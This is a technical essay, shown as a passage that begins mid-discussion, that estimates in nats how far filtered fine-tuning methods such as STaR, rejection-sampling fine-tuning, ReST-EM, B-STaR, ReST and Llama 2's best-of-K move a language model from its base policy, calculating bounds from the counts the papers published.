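Longer outputs usually give noisier estimates. When the shift consists of many small changes spread over the tokens, the variance of ℓ is about twice the KL. At 2 nats, the standard deviation is then about 2, and 100 samples give a standard error of about 0.2. At 50 nats, the standard deviation is about 10, and the same number of samples gives a standard error of about 1. Differences between prompts add noise, so for a fixed number of samples it's better to use many prompts with one output each than a few prompts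 with many outputs.

A student that exactly reproduces a strict filter's target has the same ℓ for every output to a given prompt, which is log 4 for the maths problem. If ℓ varies widely between correct answers to the same prompt, the student has learned something besides the filter.

The base policy's probabilities must use the temperature at which it produced the training data, and the student's must use the temperature at which it will run, which may be different. For example, if the base policy samples at temperature 0.7 and a student learns to copy its unfiltered outputs, the student reproduces them when sampled at temperature 1. Sampling the student at 0.7 sharpens the distribution a second time. In the earlier toy model of a 40-token summary with two options per token, this second sharpening adds 0.94 nats of KL divergence without any selection.

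Sampling rules that exclude unlikely tokens can make the KL infinite, because the student may write a token that the base policy's rule excludes. A developer can avoid this by turning such rules off for both models during the measurement.

The prompts should include training prompts, held-out prompts from the same source, and prompts from unrelated tasks. A high KL on training prompts but a low one on held-out prompts suggests memorization. A high KL on unrelated prompts means training changed the model's behavior on tasks the filter was never applied to.

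Perplexity under the base policy can't replace this measurement. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Lee and colleagues report that their self-generated safety data had a perplexity of 1.55 under the original Qwen3-1.7B, against 7.35 for a dataset from a larger teacher. A perplexity of 1.55 is 0.44 nats per token, or 219 nats over 500 tokens. As they note, this total is the KL plus the entropy of the data. Perplexity can therefore be low even when the outputs have lost variety. Kruszewski and colleagues found one problem on which a model trained with reinforcement learning wrote the same proof 16 times, and that proof was also very likely under the base model. If a student always writes the same 100-token proof, at 0.1 nats per token under the base policy, its perplexity is only 1.11 but its KL is 10 nats.

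### The student's acceptance rate as a check

A cheaper check is to run the student's outputs through the same filter and count how many pass. The identity from Kim and colleagues that split the KL of the algebra-only rule also shows what this number measures, once the student takes the place of the base policy:

KL(target‖student) = KL(target‖filtered student) − log(student's acceptance rate)

The *filtered student* is the distribution of the student's outputs that pass. In the maths example, 80% of the target's answers use algebra and 20% use a diagram. Suppose 54% of the student's answers are correct and use algebra, 6% are correct and use a diagram, and 40% are wrong. The student's acceptance rate is 0.6, which contributes -log(0.6), or 0.511 nats. The filtered student is 90% algebra and 10% diagram, and the KL of the target from it is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.1), or 0.044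 nats. The KL of the target from the unfiltered student is the sum, 0.56 nats, and comes almost entirely from the student's wrong answers.

The other term is never negative, so −log(student's acceptance rate) is a lower bound on the remaining distance. Putting the acceptance rates from before and after training into the two-term KL formula for pass and fail also gives a lower bound on the distance moved.

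Kim and colleagues applied *distributional policy gradient* (DPG) to their "amazing" filter. DPG samples from the student as it trains and gives more weight to passing outputs that the student writes too rarely. It raised the acceptance rate from 0.0023 to 0.416, so the student moved at least 1.85 nats and was still at least 0.88 nats short of the target. Ordinary fine-tuning on filtered base samples stopped improving earlier. Only about 1,800 texts from a budget of 800,000 samples would pass the filter, and those texts don't change as the student learns.

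The acceptance rate doesn't measure changes among the outputs that pass. If one solution in a thousand passes the script by exploiting a bug, a student that writes only such solutions has an acceptance rate of 1 but is at least 6.9 nats from the base policy. Kim and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they prompted the model to include the word "amazing". Acceptance rose without any training, but the passing texts were much more alike. Their score for shared five-word phrases was 0.156, compared with 0.032 for the true target and 0.040 for the passing texts from DPG. The prompted model also tended to put the word near the beginning.

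An average acceptance rate can also rise while some prompts get worse. Kruszewski and colleagues trained a theorem prover on problems in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check. Training with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt, made a single attempt more likely to succeed, but the base model did better with 16 attempts per problem. GRPO made many medium-difficulty problems easy, but some that the base model could sometimes solve became unsolvable within 256 attempts. Another of their methods, which puts more emphasis on covering the whole filtered distribution, made only three problems unsolvable, though it improved single attempts less.

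### Targets that no student can match

Even with unlimited data and training, a language model can't exactly match some filtered distributions. It turns its scores into probabilities with a softmax function, which never gives exactly zero. Kim and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can therefore make a forbidden output rare but can't eliminate it.

They also prove that, if P ≠ NP, there are cases where the language model and the filter are both efficient, but no efficient model that writes one token after another has exactly the filtered distribution. P ≠ NP is the widely believed conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. In the proof, the base model writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and the filter checks the solution. An efficient model that matched the filtered distribution would write a puzzle only if it had a solution.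 One could then use its token probabilities to determine quickly whether any given puzzle was solvable, which would contradict P ≠ NP.

The theorem applies to specially constructed cases and doesn't limit how close an approximation can get. But it's common for the right probabilities of early tokens to depend on how likely the finished text is to pass a check. Suppose a model begins with A or B equally often, and a banned word follows A 90% of the time and never follows B. Filtering complete texts leaves A at the start of only 9% of those that remain, for a KL of 0.60 nats from the original model. Blocking the banned word when it comes up also removes it completely, but A still starts half the texts and the KL is almost twice as large, at 1.15 nats.

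### Measured KL after training on correct answers

Chen and colleagues measured the KL of models trained on their own filtered outputs and compared them with models trained by reinforcement learning. They drew five answers per prompt from the original model, kept all the correct ones and trained the model on them for two epochs (passes through the data). They trained a second group of models on correct answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, and a third using GRPO with a KL penalty of 0.05. The tasks were instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown. The table shows the KL in nats and, in parentheses, the average loss of accuracy on other tasks in percentage points.

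| Model and task | Own correct answers | Larger model's correct answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 52.4 (6.9) | 61.1 (26.2) | 2.6 (1.6) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 39.3 (34.6) | 48.4 (28.9) | 4.1 (0.3) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 796.7 (25.3) | 1254.7 (24.2) | 70.6 (−0.6) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 (3.0) | 47.8 (6.2) | 1.5 (0.6) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 (14.0) | 9.2 (11.9) | 0.4 (0.5) |
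| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 (19.5) | 846.6 (29.5) | 34.9 (0.9) |

Filtered fine-tuning moved the models 7 to 26 times as far from the base policy as GRPO did, measured by KL(base‖student). Because this KL puts the base policy first, it isn't comparable with log(1/α) or the other KLs for filters, and it would be infinite for a perfect student of a strict filter. The figures are also estimates from only 100 evaluation examples, and the KL penalty may have limited how far GRPO moved the models.

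Even so, the Countdown results are too large for the correctness filter to explain. If training raises the pass rate on a problem from 25% to 99% without changing the relative probabilities among correct answers or among incorrect ones, KL(base‖student) is 2.9 nats. A figure near 800 almost certainly reflects changes in the wording, format or length of answers, not just in how often they are correct.

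An experiment on a much smaller model suggests that the target distribution doesn't cause the extra movement in Chen and colleagues' models. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small network to label handwritten digits, counting a label as correct if it matched the digit's parity. They then measured how much the network forgot about classifying pictures of clothing. One version trained on labels from the distribution that a correctness filter produces, which is the always-correct distribution closest to the original network's predictions. It forgot less than the version trained with reinforcement learning. With only ten possible labels, sampling covers this target well, whereas five samples per prompt cover very little of a distribution over long texts. The extra movement in Chen and colleagues' models may therefore come from the finite data and the training settings.

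### KL and forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that KL measured on the new task predicts how much a model forgets about old ones. In the digit experiment, a quadratic function of KL(base‖student) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and one of KL(student‖base) explained 93%. For language models trained on maths, science questions and tool use, KL(base‖student) explained 71%.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL and lost accuracy, with a correlation of 0.52 and clear exceptions. Qwen trained on its own correct answers lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0 nats on MMLU, but only 3 points at 25.0 nats on IFEval. KL seems to be a useful warning sign when comparing runs on the same task, but it predicts lost accuracy poorly across tasks.

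Both groups found that models forget less when their training data comes from the current model. On science questions, Shenfeld and colleagues tested a method that keeps sampling from the model as it changes and trains only on the correct answers. This method matched the accuracy of fine-tuning on GPT-4o's correct answers but produced a much smaller KL. It behaved much like GRPO, which penalizes wrong answers as well as rewarding correct ones. Their GRPO runs had no KL penalty, so a KL penalty can't explain the smaller KL.

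That comparison changed both where the answers came from and how often they were refreshed. Chen and colleagues' results help separate these effects. Their models forgot a lot even when trained on their own answers, if all of those answers came from the original model. When they instead drew and filtered new answers at the start of each epoch, Qwen models matched or exceeded the accuracy of those trained on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting.

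## How hard STaR and other correctness filters select

Checking the final answer is usually a mild filter. In the published runs of STaR and rejection-sampling fine-tuning, its KL divergence is 0.1 to 1.4 nats once the model can solve a fair share of the problems. Other steps, such as removing duplicates or showing the model the answer, can shift the training data more than the check does. The papers report sample counts and accuracies but no KL for their filters, so every KL, range and maximum ratio below is calculated from the published counts.

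### STaR selects problems, not answers

Zelikman and colleagues ran STaR on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. In each round, they prompted the model with a few worked examples, and it wrote one rationale and one answer per problem. They then fine-tuned the original GPT-J, not the previous round's model, on the rationales that led to right answers.

The paper describes the decoding as greedy, which means temperature 0, although it also mentions a "low sampling temperature". Under greedy decoding, the model has one output for each problem, with probability 1. The filter keeps that output if it is right, so the KL on that problem is 0, and drops the problem from the training data if it is wrong. Because the filter never chooses between answers to the same problem, the pooled KL comes entirely from the shift in the distribution of prompts.

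The table covers the runs without hints on CommonsenseQA (five-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and GSM8K (grade-school word problems). The paper gives the share of training problems used to train the final model. The table's first-round figure is instead GPT-J's accuracy on held-out problems before any training.

| Dataset and round | Problems kept | Pooled KL in nats (calculated) | Maximum ratio (calculated) |
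|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, first | about 36.6% | 1.01 | 2.7 |
| CommonsenseQA, final | 69.7% | 0.36 | 1.4 |
| GSM8K, first | about 3.1% | 3.47 | 32 |
| GSM8K, final | 25.0% | 1.39 | 4.0 |

Each row compares the kept data with the outputs of that round's model. The paper plots accuracy for the rounds in between only for a third task, adding numbers.

If the temperature was low but not zero, the pooled KL is the same, because it depends only on the share kept, but how it splits between selecting problems and selecting answers could change. In the final CommonsenseQA round, the per-problem KL, averaged over the kept data, could range from 0, if every problem always passes or always fails, to 0.36, if all problems have the same pass rate. We can't distinguish these cases with only one output per problem.

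STaR raised GPT-J's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 36.6% to 68.8%. A model that only copied the kept outputs would solve just the problems GPT-J had already solved, so the gain comes from generalization. Training on rationales for solved problems changes what the model writes for the others. It also changed the rationales for questions that GPT-J already answered correctly, and crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's rationale for these questions above the original.

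The later datasets have infinite KL from the original greedy policy because they contain rationales to which that policy gave probability zero. This is true of any rationale from a later student that solved a problem greedy GPT-J had first got wrong. Assuming that accuracy on the training problems matched the held-out figures, such rationales make up at least 47% of the final CommonsenseQA data and at least 88% of the final GSM8K data.

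Measuring against GPT-J at temperature 1 gives a finite KL, but it mixes selection with the effect of greedy decoding. For a single greedy output, the KL is minus the log of its probability at temperature 1. If the average token has a probability of 80%, a 100-token rationale has a KL of about 22 nats, even without filtering. The paper doesn't report these probabilities.

The check also passes lucky guesses. A random guess on CommonsenseQA is right 20% of the time. If GPT-J reasoned soundly on 21% of the questions and guessed on the rest, it would score about 37%, and 43% of the kept rationales would be lucky guesses. The filter would make lucky guesses and sound rationales each 2.7 times as common. Zelikman and colleagues sampled at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 to find more correct answers, but the resulting models were worse. They explain that higher temperatures make it much more likely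 that a right answer follows from wrong reasoning.

### Rationalization: the extra shift from a hint

STaR has an optional step called *rationalization* for problems the model gets wrong. The prompt now includes the right answer as a hint, and the model writes a new rationale. If the rationale ends in the right answer, STaR adds it to the training data without the hint, so the student learns to write such rationales unaided.

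The acceptance rate no longer limits the shift, because the samples don't come from the base policy. Let hinted(y) be the probability of output y with the hint, base(y) its probability without the hint, and α_h the share of hinted outputs that pass. The kept outputs follow hinted(y)/α_h. Dividing by base(y), taking the log and averaging over the kept outputs gives

KL(kept‖base) = log(1/α_h) + average of log( hinted(y) / base(y) )

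The first term is the KL of an ordinary filter. The extra term measures how much more likely the hint made the kept rationales. α_h does not bound this term, because a model given the hint can produce text that the base policy would almost never write.

Any distribution that is always correct has a KL of at least log(1/p), where p is the pass rate without the hint. The extra term from the hint is therefore at least log(α_h/p), where α_h is the acceptance rate with the hint. Suppose the model solves a problem 2% of the time unaided and 80% of the time with the hint. The acceptance rate alone gives 0.22 nats, but the true KL is at least 3.91, so the hint adds at least 3.69 nats.

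The KL equals this minimum if the hinted rationales have the same distribution as the correct rationales the model writes unaided. In that case, hinting gives the same result as rejection sampling, but in one attempt instead of 50. Zelikman and colleagues describe the step similarly, as sampling rationales conditional on the answer.

A real model may instead argue backwards from the hint. In one of the paper's examples, the question is where Billy might have been when he bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France. The rationale describes people waiting for flights at an airport but ends with "train station", which was the hint. Without the hint, the same rationale would almost certainly have ended in "airport", so most of the log ratio probably comes from the last few words. The filter passes the output because the answer matches. *Beyond Human Data* reports that rationalization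 substantially increased the number of right answers with wrong reasoning in preliminary experiments.

Any KL above log(1/p) is the divergence of the hinted rationales from ordinary correct ones. Suppose a rationale has 50 tokens and the hint makes each of them 10% more likely on average. The hint then adds 50 × log 1.1, or 4.77 nats. The 80% acceptance rate adds log(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, for a total of 4.99. This is 1.08 nats more than the 3.91 from filtering for correctness alone at a pass rate of 2%.

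A developer can measure the extra term by scoring each kept rationale with and without the hint in the prompt. Zelikman and colleagues don't report these scores, but their counts show how much of the training data came from hinted rationales. In the final CommonsenseQA round, the model solved 78.2% of the training problems unaided, and hinted rationales covered another 8.5%. The hint worked on 39% of the remaining problems and supplied about 10% of the training data. On GSM8K, it worked on under 1% of the remaining problems and supplied about 2% of the data.

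The KL for CommonsenseQA can't be calculated from the combined share of 86.7% alone, because the density ratios of the tenth produced with hints could be very large. That calculation would give only 0.14 nats, compared with 0.36 for the run without hints.

Hints mattered most for addition. GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit sums rose from below 1% before training to 32% after one round with rationalization. If its pass rate on a typical sum at temperature 1 was also below 1%, each correct worked solution in the training data represents at least 4.6 nats of selection.

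### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning: keeping distinct solutions

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, fine-tuned several of Meta's open LLaMA models on the 7,473 human-written solutions in the GSM8K training set. They used these fine-tuned models as the base policies and sampled 100 solutions per problem from each at temperature 0.7, so their filter could choose among several answers to the same problem.

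The filter removed solutions with a wrong answer or a wrong calculation, then kept one solution for each distinct list of equations, counting 3+4=7 and 4+3=7 as different. The team trained the original pre-trained model, not the base policy, on both the kept solutions and the human-written ones.

| Base policy | Correct per 100 | KL of correctness check (calculated) | Distinct per 100 | Upper limit on pooled KL (calculated) | Upper limit on maximum ratio (calculated) |
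|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 53.3 | 0.63 | 5.25 | 2.95 | 19 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 60.8 | 0.50 | 5.19 | 2.96 | 19 |
| LLaMA 13B | 62.5 | 0.47 | 5.26 | 2.95 | 19 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 71.6 | 0.33 | 5.29 | 2.94 | 19 |
| LLaMA 33B | 88.7 | 0.12 | 2.78 | 3.58 | 36 |
| LLaMA 33B, temperature 1.0 | 82.4 | 0.19 | 4.77 | 3.04 | 21 |

The limits treat the number of distinct solutions as the number of samples kept. The published dataset size of about 47,000 examples supports this, because 5.25 sampled solutions and one human solution per problem make 46,706 examples.

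Every kept sample is correct, so the KL of the correctness check is a lower bound on the pooled KL of the sampled data. For LLaMA 7B, the pooled KL is between 0.63 and 2.95 nats. Where it falls in that range depends mainly on how evenly the correct solutions are spread across the equation lists.

Suppose 100 samples for a problem include 53 correct solutions with 5 different equation lists. If the lists are about equally common, removing duplicates reduces them all by about the same factor, and the KL stays near 0.63 nats. If one list accounts for 49 of the solutions and the others appear once each, the KL is about 2.2 nats. The common list falls from 49% of the model's answers to 20% of the kept data, and each rare list rises from 1% to 20%.

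Many problems seem to be closer to the uneven case. For LLaMA 7B, raising the number of samples from 50 to 100 increased the number of distinct lists per problem from 3.94 to 5.25, so many of the lists must be rare. The algorithm also selects within each list. When several solutions share the same equations, it keeps the one whose wording differs most from the other kept solutions.

Yuan and colleagues also trained on all the correct samples, including duplicates, for a total of about 400,000 examples. This is a plain correctness filter, with a KL of 0.63 nats for LLaMA 7B. Removing duplicates raised accuracy by 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points on three of the four models tested and lowered it by 1.9 points on LLaMA 7B. This may have multiplied the KL several times, but its effect on accuracy was small and inconsistent.

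LLaMA 33B passed the correctness check most often but had the fewest distinct solutions, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the training problems. Fine-tuning on its kept samples did not improve accuracy, which was 54.5% compared with 54.6% for the base policy. The correctness check alone would put the kept data only 0.12 nats from the model's own output, but some solutions may be up to 36 times as common in the kept data as in that output.

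The paper gives averages over all problems, so the KL per problem is uncertain. For the correctness check on LLaMA 7B, the average KL over solved problems could be as low as 0 nats, if about half of the problems always pass and the rest never do, or as high as 2.2 nats, if some problems pass once in 100 attempts and the others always pass. A histogram of correct solutions per problem would resolve this uncertainty, except for the problems that are most rarely solved.

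The limits in the table don't cover the human solutions, which make up 16% of the training data. The base policies had trained on those solutions and might reproduce many of them, but the solutions' density ratios aren't guaranteed to stay below 19.

Pooling samples from several models weakens the guarantee further. Yuan and colleagues pooled 400 samples per problem from the four smaller models and kept an average of 12.84 distinct solutions. LLaMA 7B reached 49.3% when trained on this data, compared with 41.7% on its own samples. Relative to an equal mixture of the four base policies, the pooled KL is at most 3.44 nats and the maximum ratio is at most 31. These limits don't apply relative to LLaMA 7B alone, because another model may have written solutions that LLaMA 7B would almost never produce.

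### ReST-EM: a cap of ten solutions per problem

*Beyond Human Data* tests its method, ReST-EM, on Google's PaLM 2 models. In each round, the current model writes 32 solutions for each of 7,500 problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, or 64 for each of 2,342 programming problems. It samples each token at temperature 0.7 from the 40 most likely candidates. The filter keeps up to 10 correct solutions per problem. Each round then fine-tunes the original PaLM 2 on the kept solutions.

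The cap affects only problems with pass rates above roughly 31% (10/32) on MATH and 16% (10/64) on programming. Below those rates, the pipeline keeps every correct solution. On MATH, a problem solved in 10 of 32 samples gets the same weight as one solved in all 32.

The text doesn't state how many samples passed, but it does mention that about 5,000 of the MATH problems had at least one correct solution. This is enough for a range:

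- If the model always solved those 5,000 problems, the filter would only remove the other third of the problems. The pooled KL would be log 1.5, or 0.41 nats.
- If the model solved each of them exactly once, the pipeline would keep 5,000 of 240,000 samples. The pooled KL would be 3.87 nats, with a maximum ratio of 48.

A published figure for the share of first-round training samples that were correct would narrow the range greatly. PaLM 2-L, the largest model tested, reached 41.9% on the MATH test set after three rounds, and the reported gain of 6.34 points suggests that it started near 36%. If 36% of the first-round training samples were also correct, the pooled KL would be between 1.0 and 1.2 nats, however the correct samples were spread over the 5,000 problems. The 36% is only a guess for the training samples, because the test used greedy decoding and different problems.

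Selection strength is harder to measure in later rounds. Retraining the original model each round discards the previous student's weights, and the paper finds that this improves results on a coding benchmark outside the training set. But the previous student still generates the training data, so any preference it learned for certain kinds of solutions carries over into the next dataset. The density ratios of successive rounds therefore still multiply.

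The paper also tested whether one large round could replace several small ones. Tripling the number of solutions per problem in a single round gave 40.3% on MATH, compared with 41.0% after two regular rounds and 41.9% after three. Drawing more samples from the same base policy doesn't change the target distribution on any problem, but it samples that distribution better and finds correct solutions to a few more hard problems. Further rounds change the base policy, which is probably why they did slightly better.

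Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with each round, but rounds after the first improved accuracy on the MATH test set only slightly, and the second round made the programming results worse. The authors suspect overfitting to the small set of training problems.

### Choosing among correct answers

Two pipelines with the same correctness check can differ a lot in which correct answers they keep. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) describes three versions of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. All three start from solutions that are correct, end properly and pass a length filter. One trains on all of these solutions, another on the solution a verifier model rates highest, and the third on a targeted mixture.

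Suppose a model writes 16 solutions to a problem and 8 meet all the conditions. Keeping all 8 has a KL of log 2, or 0.69 nats, and a maximum ratio of 2. Keeping only the one of these that the verifier scores highest adds a best-of-8 selection. If the verifier's scores never tie, this adds 1.20 nats, for a total of 1.90, and raises the maximum ratio to 16.

As with any filter, the acceptance rate has to include the correct solutions lost to the stopping and length conditions.

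Small differences in selection are hard to link to results because the accuracies are noisy. Training on all eligible solutions gave 60.1% on easy and medium problems with one random seed and 55.7% with another. The targeted mixture gave 42.9% and 37.0% on hard problems. Even for the same trained model, accuracy could vary by about three points depending on how the software batched the test problems. Such noise could produce the differences of about two points that Yuan and colleagues found between keeping and removing duplicates.

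Greedy accuracy is also a poor substitute for an acceptance rate. One generator in the geometry paper, trained for diversity, averaged 39.0% on hard problems with greedy decoding, but its samples included a correct solution for 81.9% of them. A correctness filter on those samples would lose 18% of the hard problems, so the pooled KL would be at least 0.20 nats. The maximum would depend on how often samples for each of the other problems passed.

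### B-STaR: a filter that changes every round

Zeng and colleagues designed B-STaR to adjust the temperature and the filter as the model changes. In their main maths experiment, they sampled 64 solutions from Mistral-7B for each of 11,500 problems per round and aimed to select 67,500. Each round continued training the previous round's model instead of restarting from the original.

The filter is less strict than a correctness check. Each solution gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus the score of its weakest reasoning step, which a model rates between −1 and 1. The filter keeps solutions whose total exceeds a threshold of 0 in the first round and −0.1 afterwards. By this formula, almost every correct solution passes, but so does a wrong one if its weakest step scores above the threshold. Lowering the threshold therefore admits more wrong answers.

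The target of 67,500 solutions is 9.2% of the 736,000 sampled. If the pipeline met the target and trained on everything that passed, the pooled KL for a round is at most 2.39 nats and the maximum ratio at most 10.9. If more solutions passed and the pipeline picked 67,500 of them at random, both limits are lower. The paper doesn't give the acceptance rates.

It does publish a *balance score* for every round, which B-STaR tries to maximize when it chooses its settings. For a problem with n selected solutions, of which n′ are correct and different from each other, the score is

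min(n′/6, 1) · n′/n

The 6 is roughly the number of selected solutions wanted per problem. The first factor rewards having enough correct solutions, and the second rewards a low share of wrong ones. Suppose 16 of the 64 solutions are correct and all are different:

| Solutions kept | Balance score (calculated) | KL in nats (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| All 64 | 0.25 | 0 |
| The 16 correct ones | 1 | 1.39 |
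| 2 correct ones | 0.33 | 1.39 if picked at random, up to 3.47 otherwise |

The score is low both for a filter that hardly selects and for one that keeps too few solutions, so it can't replace the KL, but it does set an upper limit on it. The average score rose from 0.470 in the first round to 0.679 in the ninth. Since the score is never more than n′/6, the filter must have kept an average of at least 2.8 correct solutions per problem in the first round and 4.1 in the ninth. These are 4.4% and 6.4% of the 64 samples, so the pooled KL was at most 3.12 nats in the first round and 2.75 in the ninth. The scores don't set a useful lower limit.

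These limits are relative to each round's own model at that round's temperature. The temperature rose from 0.5 in the first round to 1.1 in the fifth, then stayed between 0.9 and 1.1. That change alone could shift the distribution more than the filter does. In the earlier toy model with two options per token, moving from temperature 0.5 to 1.1 shifts the distribution by 0.11 nats per token, or 11 nats over a 100-token solution, without any selection.

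The same settings can also work very differently at different stages of training. A run that used B-STaR's final settings from the start (temperature 1.1, threshold −0.1) scored 40.4% on GSM8K and 18.2% on MATH. A run fixed at temperature 1.0 and threshold 0 scored 46.8% and 23.2%, and B-STaR itself, which adjusts both settings during training, reached 53.8% and 27.8%. Adjusting only the temperature gave 53.1% and 25.0%, and adjusting only the threshold gave 49.1% and 24.6%. Zeng and colleagues explain that a weak model needs a low temperature to write enough correct solutions, while a stronger one needs a higher temperature to keep its solutions varied.

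## How hard ReST and best-of-n distillation select, with one table for all methods

ReST and best-of-n distillation rank outputs by a reward model's score instead of checking an answer. If the developers publish how many outputs they rank and how many they keep, readers can calculate the KL in a line or two. A score cut-off alone isn't enough, because readers can't work out from it what share of the outputs passed.

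### ReST: rising thresholds on one batch

Gulcehre and colleagues alternate between two steps. In the *Grow* step, the current model translates every source sentence many times at temperature 0.8, and a reward model scores each translation. They drew 100 translations per sentence for IWSLT 2014 (German to English), 25 for the much larger WMT 2020 (Chinese to English) and 1,000 for an in-house English-to-Chinese set. In the *Improve* step, they discard every translation that scores at or below a threshold and fine-tune the model on the rest. Because sampling takes a lot of compute, they repeat the Improve step on the same batch with a higher threshold each time. Each Improve step starts from the previous step's model and uses a lower learning rate, because the datasets shrink and models overfit small datasets quickly.

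Rewards range from 0 to 1, and the thresholds come from the list 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, where 0 keeps the whole batch. Runs with fewer than six Improve steps skip the lowest thresholds, so the runs with five steps on IWSLT, four on WMT and two on the in-house set should all end at a threshold of 0.99.

The paper doesn't give the fraction of translations that passes each threshold, so the KL of these filters is unknown. It reports that the average reward in every dataset was at most 0.7, which sets a weak lower limit on the KL of the last filter. That filter keeps translations that score above 0.99, and they can make up at most 0.7/0.99, or about 71%, of the batch without pushing the average above 0.7. Its pooled KL is therefore at least log(0.99/0.7), or about 0.35 nats. Nothing in the paper sets an upper limit. If one translation in a thousand scores above 0.99, the pooled KL is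 6.9 nats.

Gulcehre and colleagues point out that a single threshold for all sentences can also leave the harder ones with no training data. On IWSLT, they tested a version that sets a separate threshold for each sentence, at a percentile of its candidates' scores. Results improved as the percentile rose, levelled off after the 90th, and were similar overall to those with a single threshold.

The percentile version is much easier to measure. At the 90th percentile, it keeps 10 of the 100 candidates for every sentence, so the prompt mix doesn't change and the maximum ratio is 10. The KL is therefore at most log 10, or 2.30 nats. Without ties, it is about 2.0 nats, below this bound because the cut-off depends, as in best-of-n, on which other candidates the model wrote.

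Another version sets the cut-off between the mean and the maximum of the candidates' scores, at γ · max + (1−γ) · mean. The same γ can give very different selection strengths, depending on how the scores are distributed. With γ = 0.5 and 100 candidates, about a quarter pass if the scores are spread evenly over a range, and the KL is about 1.4 nats. If the scores thin out exponentially towards the top, the maximum lies far above most of them, so only about 4.5% pass and the KL is about 3.1 nats.

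### Why only the last threshold counts

Any translation that scores above 0.99 also scores above 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8. The thresholds are nested, so the data for the last Improve step is the same whether or not the earlier steps took place. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 translations and the thresholds keep these numbers:

| Threshold | Translations kept | KL from the batch (nats) | Share of the previous set that passes |
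|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 400 | 0.92 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 200 | 1.61 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 100 | 2.30 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 3.00 | 50% |

The KL of the final target is 3.00 nats. Adding up the KL column would give 7.82, which is too high because it counts the loosest filter four times. Adding the negative logs of the shares in the last column gives the right total, 0.92 + 0.69 + 0.69 + 0.69, or 3.00 allowing for rounding.

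The earlier steps still affect the student because it trains on the 400 translations first and the 50 last. If the last step ends early, the student may be closer to one of the looser targets, which changes the student's KL but not the filter's.

A second Grow step samples from the student, so its acceptance rate measures selection relative to the student, not the original model. If the student differs from the original model in a way the filter didn't select for, such as writing shorter sentences, the second batch will too, and neither acceptance rate measures that difference.

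The published rewards suggest that students fall well short of the target. After one Grow step and four Improve steps on IWSLT, the threshold had reached at least 0.95, so a student that matched its target would average above 95 on the paper's 100-point scale. But the average on held-out sentences was 77.8, compared with 70.9 for the supervised model that ReST started from. A second Grow step with three Improve steps raised it to 83.1.

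Gulcehre and colleagues also applied best-of-n to the trained models, which gives a rough idea of how much selection the student absorbed. Their best ReST model with fewer than 10 samples matched the supervised model with 200. If the ReST model behaved like best-of-m of the supervised model, then taking the best of n samples from it would equal best-of-nm of the supervised model. Since nm is 200 and n is less than 10, m would have to be more than 20. Best-of-20 has a KL of 2.05 nats by the formula. This compares only rewards, and the student could have moved much farther from the supervised model in ways that the reward model doesn't score.

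More selection also eventually stopped helping. A second Grow step raised reward further, but a single Grow step did best in human evaluations. Gulcehre and colleagues found that the reward model generalizes worse as the policy moves away from the original one. The reward model also had known flaws, such as occasionally scoring a translation higher when the sentence appeared twice. The percentile filter could make such translations up to 10 times as common in the training data.

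### The human translations in the mix

ReST adds the original human translations to every batch, partly to stop the model from drifting too far. They go through the same filter. If λ is the share of the batch that the model wrote, the target for a threshold τ is proportional to

( (1−λ) · human(y) + λ · base(y) ) for outputs with a reward above τ, and 0 otherwise

The kept fraction therefore measures selection from this mixture, not from the model alone. With one human translation per sentence, human translations make up about 1% of the batch on IWSLT and 4% on WMT. Filtering can raise that share. If 60% of the human translations on WMT pass and 10% of the model's do, the human share rises from about 4% of the batch to 19% of the kept data.

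The filter's maximum ratio doesn't cover these translations, just as it doesn't cover the human solutions in rejection-sampling fine-tuning. If the developers publish a separate acceptance rate for the model-written data, someone who relies on the model's record can apply the 1/α limit to that part. The human part needs its own justification, for example that people wrote and checked it.

### Llama 2: best-of-K from the largest model

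In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) used best-of-n to train Meta's Llama 2 chat models. For each prompt, they sampled K answers from the most recent model, kept the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned on the kept answers. They trained five successive versions, V1 to V5, and used no other reinforcement-learning method up to V4. After that, they also applied PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to the model trained on selected answers.

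The description of the procedure doesn't state K. It does show how the best reward rises as the number of samples increases from 1 to 100, and it discusses the best temperature for 10 to 100 samples. If K was between 10 and 100, the formula gives a KL of 1.40 to 3.62 nats for one round, and the maximum ratio is between 10 and 100. The procedure keeps one answer per prompt, so the prompt mix doesn't change.

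These figures describe the selection from the 70-billion-parameter model, the only one that the team sampled. They trained the smaller chat models on its selected answers. For a smaller model, the KL from its own outputs has an extra term:

KL(kept‖small) = KL(kept‖large) + average of log( large(y) / small(y) )

The average is over the kept answers. It has the same form as the extra term for STaR's hints, and K doesn't limit it. Suppose the small model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability 5% lower than the large model does. The extra term is then 200 × log(1/0.95), or 10.3 nats, nearly three times the KL of best-of-100. So the small model's record is weak evidence about the data it learns from. The large model's is more relevant, because the target is at most K times as likely as the large model to produce any given kind of answer. Touvron and colleagues leave the effects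 of this distillation to future work.

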